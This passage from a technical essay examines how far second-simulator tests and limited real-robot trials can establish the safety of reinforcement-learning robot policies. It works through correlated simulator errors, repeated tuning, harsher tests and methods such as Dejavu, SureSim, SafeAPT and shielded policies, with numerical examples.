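A failure in B may also come from an error in the simulator itself. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. A policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

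They traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, the physics engine. Because of this threshold, the engine detected an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall when the two weren't touching. It then removed the false overlap in a single step, which required a speed of about 5 metres per second. On five tasks that involve containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an ejection. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

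These manipulation policies were scored on task success, but a safety test could go wrong in the same way. If the safety metric penalized fast-moving objects, an engineer might reject a careful policy because an error in the physics engine sent a can flying.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the engine had determined an episode's outcome by replaying the recorded commands exactly while limiting how fast the engine could push overlapping objects apart. Of the 40 failures with an ejection, 21 became successes. But the policy had also succeeded in 19 episodes with an ejection, sometimes because the can landed back in the basket, and 10 of those 19 became failures. Correcting both kinds of error raised the success rate from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent. Correcting only the failures would have raised it to 91.2 per cent. An engineer who looks for simulator errors only after a policy fails will therefore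 overestimate how well policies perform.

Another check is to repeat the failed test in a further simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends this for driving software, after finding that some failures occurred in only one simulator. A pair of simulators with different vehicle dynamics was better at exposing control errors, while a pair with different rendering and cameras was better at exposing perception errors. To test whether a walking robot exceeds a joint limit, an engineer would presumably want simulators with different contact and motor models, even if their graphics were similar.

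### Errors that both simulators share

Checking a policy in a second simulator works best when the two simulators' errors are unrelated. Suppose an engineer trains twenty policies, each with a true cost of 30 against a limit of 25, so none is safe. Simulator A's errors shift each measured cost up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5. The engineer picks the policy with the lowest measured cost in A, which will be about 20.7 on average. That policy appears to be well under the limit because of the optimization bias described earlier.

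The engineer then runs that policy in B, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 5. If they are independent of A's, the luck that made the policy look safe doesn't carry over, and its average cost in B is 30. If the errors are correlated, some of the luck does carry over. With a correlation of ρ, the average cost in B is

30 − ρ × (30 − 20.7).

| Correlation between the errors of A and B | Average cost of the chosen policy in B | Chance that it passes in B |
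|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 27.2 | 32% |
| 0.6 | 24.4 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 86% |

The two simulators' errors would have a correlation of 0.6 if 60 per cent of the variance in each came from shared simplifications. At that correlation, the unsafe policy passes more than half the time. Adding more simulators of the same kind wouldn't help, because the average cost in each would also be 24.4, and their agreement would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

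The example also assumes that the errors average to zero across policies. If both simulators understated every policy's cost by a further 5, all the costs in the table would fall by 5, and comparing A with B would not reveal it.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the safety costs of robot policies, but there are good reasons to expect it to be positive. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet et al., 2023) describes how robot simulators start from the same few laws of contact and friction, then relax them in different ways to make them easier to compute. Two engines can therefore relax the laws differently but still omit the same physical effects, because the laws themselves leave them out.

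Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *GAUGE*. They recorded real objects with motion-capture cameras and reproduced the scenes in three simulators, using measured physical properties but otherwise default settings. One scene was a Newton's cradle, the row of hanging metal balls in which a ball striking one end sends out the ball at the other. In Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX for rigid objects, the balls transferred only 20 per cent as much momentum as in the real cradle. In Newton, a simulator that uses MuJoCo's solver, they transferred 26 per cent. The two simulators roughly agree, but both badly underestimate the momentum transferred. If a robot's safety cost depended on how hard it knocked things away, both might make the robot look gentler than it is.

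In another scene, a metal cube slid on a turntable. Isaac Sim's error was about a sixth of the typical variation between real trials, while Newton's was 20 times that variation. Someone who ran both would see that they disagree, but not which one to believe. The experiments involved no robots or policies, and calibration might reduce the errors, so the results show only that engines with separate code can share a large error.

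Simulators can also share errors in the description of the robot. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, after fitting each one's contact settings to real data. They studied only impacts because they assumed that all three compute motion without contact identically. If so, an engineer who enters the wrong mass for a leg gets the same wrong swing from each. For Cassie, a two-legged robot landing from a jump, they found that Drake and MuJoCo were both limited by differences between the real robot and its simulated models. They suspect that the spring and joint damping values were partly responsible.

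### What neither simulator contains

A fair test uses the same definition of cost in A and B, so both results miss any hazard the definition omits. The Go1's cost, for example, counts only joints near their limits. If the robot walked into a child with its joints in mid-range, the cost would be zero in every simulator, however accurate the physics.

People are hard to include in a simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset movement patterns with a few basic reactions, which a policy could exploit. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy can learn that it never needs to brake for them. Testing the policy in B with the same pedestrians would not expose this problem, even if B used a completely different physics engine.

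Robots also change with use. Joints loosen and vibrate more as parts wear, and heat alters how motors and sensors behave. A simulator normally models the robot at one age and one temperature, so the policy tested in B may be safe on a new robot but not after a year of walking. It may also be safe on a dry floor but not on a wet one.

Sensor faults can corrupt both the policy's input and the measurement of safety. Many simulators imitate sensor error with random noise of a constant size, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors often persist over time and depend on movement, temperature and lighting. A joint sensor on a real robot might also stick at a mid-range reading while the leg keeps moving. The policy would then act on the wrong angle, and a cost calculated from that sensor would be zero even if the joint hit its mechanical stop. A simulator calculates the cost from the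 true angle, so its safety measurement doesn't have this error.

Safety mechanisms on a real robot may slow it to a stop when messages from the controller go missing, or keep it from crossing a virtual wall. They override the policy's commands and can put the robot in situations the policy never encountered in training, but simulators almost never include them.

An engineer can add some of these problems to B by freezing a sensor, dropping messages or weakening a motor. Each problem is then a specified difference between the simulators, and the test can measure its effect on the policy. The test still doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to add, or human behavior that nobody knows how to simulate.

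### Tuning until the policy passes

Repeated use weakens the test even if B is excellent. An engineer whose policy fails in B will usually change a training setting and try again. Suppose every version has a true cost of 30, and B's errors are independent from one version to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 as before. Each version then has a 16 per cent chance of scoring below the limit of 25 in B. The chance that at least one version passes is 50 per cent after four attempts, 82 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after twenty. Successive versions tend to resemble each other, so their errors would be correlated and the chance would rise more slowly. But the engineer also learns which changes lower the cost in B, including changes that exploit its errors, so B in effect becomes a second training simulator.

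On a closely related problem, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that reinforcement-learning researchers should state whether they are *solving* a simulator or using it as a *proxy for learning in deployment*. Solving a simulator means finding the best policy for it by any means the software allows. In deployment, a system has to learn in a single real environment and live with the consequences of every mistake.

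A researcher solving a simulator can run a thousand copies at once, return to any earlier state, and keep only the best policy found. None of this is possible in a real environment. In one of the paper's experiments, an algorithm that learned a simple game quickly with 128 parallel copies learned much more slowly with one. The paper also treats the usual way of choosing training settings as a form of solving, because researchers try many settings, restart the simulator each time, and discard the failures. In deployment, a catastrophic setting would do its damage before researchers could discard it.

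Vandergrift and colleagues also answer several objections, including the claim that a simulator's purpose is always clear from context. Their counterexample is Dreamer, a system that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game, which would be unnecessary if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, yet it trains on 64 copies of the game at once. Another objection is that researchers should use whatever methods bring the fastest progress and deal with the gaps later. Vandergrift and colleagues accept this, provided the researchers are open about what their methods rely on.

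Their "proxy" stands in for a place where learning happens, whereas B stands in for a robot on which a frozen policy runs. They set sim-to-real transfer aside because, they say, "there is no confusion in this setting on the role of the simulator". That seems too generous, since some papers call their second simulator "real". Their distinction is also useful for sim-to-sim tests. Simulator A is there to be solved, so parallel copies and restarts are legitimate. Running ten thousand copies of B is also harmless if the policy is frozen, since it only makes the measurement more precise. It becomes a problem when results from B influence the next round of training. If nine versions exceed the limit in B and an engineer reports only the tenth, the report leaves out what would have been nine unsafe deployments on a robot.

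The simplest protection is to keep one simulator unused until the final policy is chosen. PolySim did this by leaving MuJoCo out of training. This is harder for a whole research field. Jiang mentions a growing concern that researchers have fitted their algorithms and standard settings to the dynamics of popular benchmarks. Some of a new method's success on a familiar task may therefore come from years of other people's tuning.

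### Passing a harsher test

A defender of sim-to-sim testing can argue that B doesn't need to resemble the robot's real conditions if it is harder than they are. Engineers similarly test bridges with loads heavier than the traffic they will carry. If a policy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.8 stays within its budget at 0.3, and the robot's floor measures 0.6, the policy has passed a test on a more slippery floor than the robot's.

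This argument is sound provided the robot's friction lies between the values in A and B and the cost at 0.6 is no higher than the cost at 0.3. The second condition can fail because harder walking isn't always less safe. On a very slippery floor, a quadruped may barely move and so keep its joints well within their limits, while a moderately slippery floor lets it run and stumble. The engineer can check this by testing friction values in between as well as the extreme.

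The robot also has to match the simulators in every other respect that affects the cost. Suppose a policy's cost is 12 in A, and that it rises by 2 for each 0.1 drop in friction and by 6 for each 10 milliseconds of motor delay. The limit is again 25.

| | Friction coefficient | Motor delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.8 | 0 ms | 12 |
| Simulator B | 0.3 | 0 ms | 22 |
| Robot without delay | 0.6 | 0 ms | 16 |
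| Robot with delay | 0.6 | 20 ms | 28 |

The harsh test correctly predicts the result for the robot that has no delay. The other robot breaks the limit on the same floor, even though that floor is much less slippery than B's, because it has a delay that neither simulator includes. Making B's floor even more slippery wouldn't have revealed the effect of this delay.

Testing several quantities at once helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If ten physical quantities can each be higher or lower than in training, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes, and a single harsh simulator represents only one. Zubia and colleagues' theorem covers every direction of change, but there may be no useful policy that meets its conditions.

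The harsher-test argument is therefore strongest when an engineer has measured the robot and knows how it differs from A. Without those measurements, the test can make the wrong conditions harder. HRP-5P's policies, for example, were tested on uneven ground in a second simulator but had to cope with weak motors on the robot.

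## What real-world evidence can complete the case for deployment?

Only data from the real robot can establish how much a policy's cost there differs from its cost in simulator B. Engineers can collect this data by continuing to run a controller they already trust, trying the new policy in a few closely watched trials, or running the new policy with a second controller ready to take over.

### Testing a new policy on an old one's recordings

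Tangri and Calliess propose a method called Dejavu, which keeps the trusted controller running. It needs a *baseline*, a policy that already runs safely on the real system, and a *candidate*, a policy trained in simulation to replace it. One round works as follows:

1. Train the candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline, and freeze it.
2. Record runs of the baseline on the real system.
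3. Reweight the recorded costs to estimate the candidate's expected cost there.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on that cost.
5. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise record more runs and check again, up to a maximum number, and then refuse it.

A released candidate becomes the next baseline. After a refusal the old baseline stays, and the next candidate can use the same recordings.

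Reweighting works because both policies choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. Suppose that in a certain posture the baseline takes a long step 20 per cent of the time and a short step otherwise, while the candidate would take the long step 25 per cent of the time. The recordings contain too few long steps to represent the candidate, so each one counts 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 times. Each short step counts 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 times. The weight of a cost at step t is the product of these ratios up to that step:

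Ĉ = Σ γᵗ wₜ cₜ, where wₜ = Π_{i ≤ t} π_candidate(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_baseline(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The average of Ĉ over many runs of the baseline equals the candidate's expected cost on the real system. The formula contains no model of the physics because the runs were recorded on the real system.

The products can become very large. Ten long steps in a row would give a weight of 9.3, so a single recording could dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess cap the weight at about 2.7 and penalize the candidate during training for departing from the baseline. Each release can therefore change the behaviour only a little, so a large improvement takes a series of releases. Engineers could use Dejavu to refine a robot's trot, but not to replace it with a gallop that the baseline never performs.

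The confidence bound comes from a betting argument. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each run that the reweighted cost will be below the limit. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In the experiments, the first test has an α of 1.9 per cent, so the candidate passes if the money reaches 53. Because α limits the probability of reaching that level at any point, the engineer can check after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

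Even a perfectly safe candidate would need many recorded runs to pass the first test. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner with a speed limit, the cost limit is 5 but a reweighted cost could be as high as 272, so each run without any cost raises the gambler's money by less than 1 per cent. At that rate, the candidate would need about 427 runs of 1,000 steps, or 2.4 hours on a robot that takes fifty steps a second.

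### What Dejavu takes for granted

The guarantee depends on several assumptions and covers the whole series of releases. In the experiments, the probability that any released policy exceeds the limit is at most 10 per cent, made up of 7.5 per cent for all the tests together and 2.5 per cent for the initial policy.

| Assumption | How it could fail on a robot |
|---|---|
| The initial baseline is safe | The robot is new, and no policy has run on it yet |
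| The cost of one step has a known maximum | The cost depends on impact force, which has no obvious ceiling |
| The weights never reach the cap | The candidate differs too much from the baseline |
| Neither the current baseline's recordings nor its test results influenced the candidate | An engineer changes the training settings after a refusal |
| Runs are independent, and the physics and starting conditions stay the same | The motors warm up, or parts wear |

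Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1. In the experiments, the cap lowered the average to 0.80 on HalfCheetah, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, the frozen-lake grid. The missing weight makes a candidate look safer than it is. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, losing 20 per cent of the weight at every step could hide a cost of up to 20, when the limit on HalfCheetah is 5. The hidden cost is probably much smaller, because the cap removes more weight late in a run, where discounting has already shrunk the costs. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover the HalfCheetah experiment.

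### Why a poor simulator costs time but not safety

The test doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator can't raise the probability of an unsafe release above the guaranteed level. It can only produce worse candidates, which need more data to pass or can't pass at all.

The amount of data needed depends on the *slack*, the gap between the limit and the candidate's true cost. If the cost never varied between runs, a HalfCheetah candidate with a cost of 2.5 would need at least 850 runs to pass the first test, compared with 427 for a candidate with no cost. A candidate with a cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs, but Tangri and Calliess allowed each test to add only 1,024. If costs vary widely between runs, halving the slack can quadruple the data required.

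An engineer can create slack by training to a stricter limit. If the simulator understates the cost by no more than 2, a candidate trained to a limit of 1 has a cost of at most 3 on the real system, which leaves a slack of at least 2. Tangri and Calliess used the same limit in simulation as in the test environment, even though they had made the simulator optimistic, so their theory didn't guarantee that any candidate would pass. Candidates probably passed because they started from a very cautious policy and moved away from it slowly.

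### Counting the wrongly released policies

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods, using 20 seeds in each of three environments. CPO (constrained policy optimization) and HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) learn from data collected in the test environment.

| Method | Where the new policy learns | Test before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Simulator | Reweighted recordings, checked as they arrive | Unsafe releases within the promised rate; more reward than the other safe methods |
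| SPiDR | Randomized simulators | None | Safe, with less reward |
| HCPI | Recordings from the test environment | Reweighted recordings, a fixed number | Safe, but hardly improved on the initial policy |
| CPO | The test environment itself | None | Highest reward, but often over the limit |

Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps per seed in the HalfCheetah test environment, close to its maximum of 10 million. SPiDR used none during the comparison, although tuning its penalty had already required runs on three seeds per setting.

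The test environments are simulators too. For example, the HalfCheetah test has motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger than in training, and the PointGoal test adds a delay of one step. Tangri and Calliess could therefore count wrongly released policies. They estimated the true cost of every policy that Dejavu released on HalfCheetah and PointGoal from at least 256 separate runs, and from up to 2,048 if the cost was close to the limit. On a robot, the same runs would take between 85 minutes and 11 hours per policy, and some of the policies would be unsafe.

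The study therefore shows that the test can work as intended when its assumptions roughly hold, but it does not show that they hold on a robot. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a 10 per cent rate of unsafe releases. Even with no unsafe releases, the upper bound on the rate would be 13.9 per cent.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Dejavu's first baseline has no trusted predecessor, so a team has to run it to find out whether it is safe. Tangri and Calliess used 256 runs to do this on HalfCheetah and PointGoal, but a team with a physical robot might manage only 20. The team can learn more from those runs by repeating each one in simulation under the same conditions.

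Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method of this kind called SureSim. It takes the average over many simulated trials and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results on the paired trials:

estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

Suppose a policy has an average cost of 14 over a thousand simulated runs. The engineer picks twenty of those conditions at random and repeats them on the robot. The average cost is 19 on the robot and 15 in the matching simulated runs, a difference of 4, so the estimated average cost on the robot across all the conditions is 14 + 4 = 18. The robot trials alone would have given 19, which is slightly too high because the twenty conditions were harder than average.

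The correction removes the simulator's bias, however large, as long as the engineer chooses the conditions at random. The remaining uncertainty depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, describe a more general version of the estimate, in which the simulated result is a *control variate*, a related quantity whose average is known:

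estimate = real average − λ (simulated average over the pairs − simulated average over all trials).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction. The best value of λ is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With that value and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be from the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across trials. Ten real trials then give the same precision as 10/(1 − ρ²) real trials without simulation. The last column below assumes that real and simulated results have equal variance.

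| Correlation across trials | Value of ten real trials, best λ | Value of ten real trials, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53 | 50 |
| 0.72 | 21 | 18 |
| 0.59 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

With λ = 1, a simulator with a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than one based on the robot trials alone. The best λ prevents this, but the engineer has to estimate that λ from the same few trials.

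Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had trained one policy only to put a tomato on a plate and wanted to know how well it handled other objects. For each of 60 objects, they averaged five robot runs and paired the result with the average of 100 simulated runs. The correlation was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval for the average score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.187 to 0.16. This saved more than 25 per cent of the robot trials that the same precision would otherwise have needed.

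For a second policy, π0, the result depended on where the objects started. With all four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 per cent. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest position, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator correctly made that position harder than the others, but it couldn't predict which trials would go badly in the other three.

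The correlations of 0.9 and above that other manipulation studies report compare whole policies or tasks rather than single trials, so they don't show how large the savings would be.

Even an excellent simulator can't predict the part of a real robot's results that comes from chance. Hemo and colleagues use control variates to train policies rather than test them, and their experiments are on MuJoCo benchmark tasks, but one of their theorems also applies here. The simulator can reduce the uncertainty about which situations happen to be in the data, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance in the real system, because the simulator's random events are independent of the real ones. If half the variation in a robot's results comes from chance, the correlation between simulated and real results can't exceed 0.71, and ten real trials combined with simulation are at most as precise as twenty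 real trials alone.

Small samples can also make confidence intervals too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tried an existing method based on control variates in an experiment with two simulator settings and 100 pairs. As they added simulated trials, the method's intervals contained the true average less often. The method estimates the remaining variance from the paired trials, and with few trials the estimate can be too low. SureSim instead uses the same kind of betting argument as Dejavu, which is valid for any number of trials.

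### Why rare violations are different

Most of the savings in robot trials disappear if the engineer is estimating how often a rare violation happens. Suppose a policy breaks its joint limit in 1 per cent of runs, both in simulation and on the robot, and half of the robot's violations happen in runs where the simulator also predicted one. Even with a simulator this good, the correlation is only about 0.5, so ten robot trials combined with simulation give about as precise an estimate as thirteen robot trials alone. A correlation of 0.9 would require the simulator to predict 90 per cent of the robot's violations in the right runs.

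Ten trials also have a 90 per cent chance of containing no violation. If they contain none, the real results are all zero, and the engineer can't calculate the correlation or the best λ from them. If the paired simulated runs have no violations either, the simple correction is zero and the estimate equals the simulator's own violation rate, which the trials were meant to check.

Even if the engineer somehow knew that the correlation was 0.9, ten clean trials would provide only as much information as 53, which is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.5 per cent. Even this limit is too low, because the formula describes the variance of the estimate, while a bound on a rare event depends more on the bad runs the sample may have missed.

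An engineer can learn more from a few trials by recording how close the robot came to a violation. A run in which a joint stops 2 degrees short of its limit counts as zero violations, as does one in which it stops 20 degrees short, but in every trial the engineer can compare the measured distance with the simulated one. Close agreement doesn't prove that the most extreme runs are safe, but a large mismatch would show up before anything breaks.

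### Choosing which policy the robot tries next

Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, use a distance of this kind to choose the robot's first trials:

1. In simulation, build a collection of policies for many different goals. Test each policy under several physical conditions and record its worst safety score. For each goal, keep the policy whose worst score is best.
2. Predict each policy's safety on the robot with a statistical model that starts from the simulated scores and adjusts them as real results arrive.
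3. Rule out every policy for which μ − κσ is below the safety limit, where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets the degree of caution.
4. Run the remaining policy with the largest expected improvement in reward, update the model and repeat.

Using the worst score avoids the averaging problem of domain randomization. If the model is accurate, a κ of 2 limits the probability of a violation to 2.3 per cent per trial. But before the first trial the model contains only simulated results, so the safety of that trial depends entirely on the simulator and on a reasonable σ.

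Kaushik and colleagues tested the method on a Kuka robot arm that hits a hockey puck across a whiteboard. The puck had to stop near a target without coming within 10 centimetres of the edge. The simulated friction ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, and the method wasn't given the real value. They compared it with three other methods. One used the simulated safety scores without correcting them, another built its collection under a single friction value, and the third searched directly for good policy settings without a collection.

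They had already run all four methods in simulation, with the friction hidden in the same way. The rates below assume that every experiment ran all of its trials, 20 in simulation and 15 on the robot.

| Method | Trials with a violation, simulation | Trials with a violation, robot |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.4% | 0% |
| Single friction value | 3.7% | 20% |
| Direct search | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Uncorrected simulated scores | 79% | 29% |

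This is a rare case in which researchers measured the same safety violations in simulation and on a robot for several methods. The simulated test correctly identified the best and worst methods but reversed the middle two. It predicted violation rates much less accurately. The method with a single friction value had a violation rate of 3.7 per cent in simulation and more than five times that on the robot, so an engineer who accepted it based on the simulated rate would have been badly misled.

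In the same comparison, the robot broke the limit in nearly a third of its trials when the scores were uncorrected, even though the collection contained the policies that were safest across a range of friction values. Updating the safety model with data from the robot after each shot reduced these violations to zero.

SafeAPT had no violations in eight experiments of up to 15 shots each. The shots aren't independent, because each one depends on what the model learned from the earlier ones. Counting only the eight experiments, the upper bound on the share with any violation is 31 per cent. If all 120 shots were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.5 per cent.

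Hockey is also a fairly forgiving task. Each policy is a fixed stroke that doesn't react to what the robot senses, and similar strokes send the puck to similar places. The statistical model relies on this smoothness, so its predictions would probably be less reliable for a walking robot.

### Putting a shield around the policy

A robot exploring unfamiliar rooms may meet danger mid-run, when waiting until the next trial to switch policies would be too late. To address this, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, train one policy to head for the goal and a backup policy to steer away from obstacles.

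A third network, the *safety critic*, estimates how close the robot will come to a collision if the backup takes over immediately. If the estimate passes a threshold, the backup overrides the other policy, a mechanism called a *shield*. The critic learns from near misses as well as collisions, and Hsu and colleagues found that it prevented many more violations than critics that learn only from whether a collision happened.

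Training has two stages before the policies are used on a real robot. In the first, called Sim, both policies and the critic learn from scratch, and collisions do no harm. In the second, called Lab, the environments are more realistic and safety matters more, so the shield is active while the policies adapt. Lab isn't a sim-to-sim test, because the policies are still learning there.

Lab also supplies a guarantee about new rooms. Hsu and colleagues train a whole distribution of policies and draw one at random for each run. The guarantee compares the distribution after Lab with the distribution before it. In a standard version of such a bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ,

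true success rate ≥ observed success rate − √( (K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of training rooms and K measures how much the distribution changed in Lab. With 1,000 rooms, a K of 5 and a δ of 1 per cent, the last term is 8 percentage points. An observed success rate of 95 per cent would then guarantee about 87 per cent in new rooms. Hsu and colleagues report guarantees of 70 to 90 per cent for performance and safety.

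The guarantee holds only if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. It therefore covers unfamiliar layouts, but it covers a real robot only if the Lab environments also represent real cameras, floors and motors. Hsu and colleagues checked this with a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each, and report that it generalized well. Ten rooms are too few to confirm a high guarantee, because even with no collisions in any of them, the upper bound on the share of rooms with a collision would be 26 per cent.

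The shield also has limits. Its critic was trained to recognize danger before it was put on the robot, so if it wrongly rates a glass door as safe, the backup doesn't take over. Tests of the shielded robot also measure the safety of the whole system, so their results don't apply to the goal-seeking policy on its own.

### Learning on the robot within a limit

A test result may no longer hold if the robot changes. Dejavu assumes fixed physics and leaves changing systems to future work. One way to handle such changes is to let the policy keep learning on the robot under tighter restrictions.

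Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, continue training a policy on a real KUKA arm, which has to reach a target and balance there without rotating its joints too far. The policy first learns in randomized simulation, and the cost limit drops to a tenth of its earlier value when training moves to the real arm. A penalty discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in simulation, so that the policy retains what it learned there. Adapting to one target takes 100 runs of up to 10 seconds each, or at most 17 minutes of movement. The stricter limit makes dangerous exploration less likely, but there is no proof that the arm stays within the limit while it learns.

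Two papers from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees for learning of this kind. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts from a cautious policy and explores under pessimistic assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The reward lost through learning is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In the paper's work on real hardware, a simulation-trained policy collected about ten minutes of initial data. More pessimism makes exploration safer but slower, which the paper describes as an inherent tradeoff.

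*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) presents a method that trains on a family of related tasks and then learns a new one safely. It proves how much data the method needs and a matching lower bound, so no other algorithm could manage with substantially less on the same problem. The experiments are navigation tasks in grid worlds, which are very different from continuous control.

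Another guarantee shows what extra robot data can and can't do. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* considers a policy that receives an estimate of the robot's physical characteristics. The paper bounds its expected cost by

d + L·ε(N),

where d is the budget, ε(N) is the expected error of the estimate after N real observations, and L is how much the cost can change per unit of error. If L is 20 and the error is 0.1, the cost can exceed the budget by at most 2, and halving the error halves the excess. But the proof assumes that training made the policy safe for every possible set of characteristics, including those of the real robot. If the mismatch is structural, no value of the estimate describes the robot correctly, and the bound doesn't apply however much data the engineer collects.
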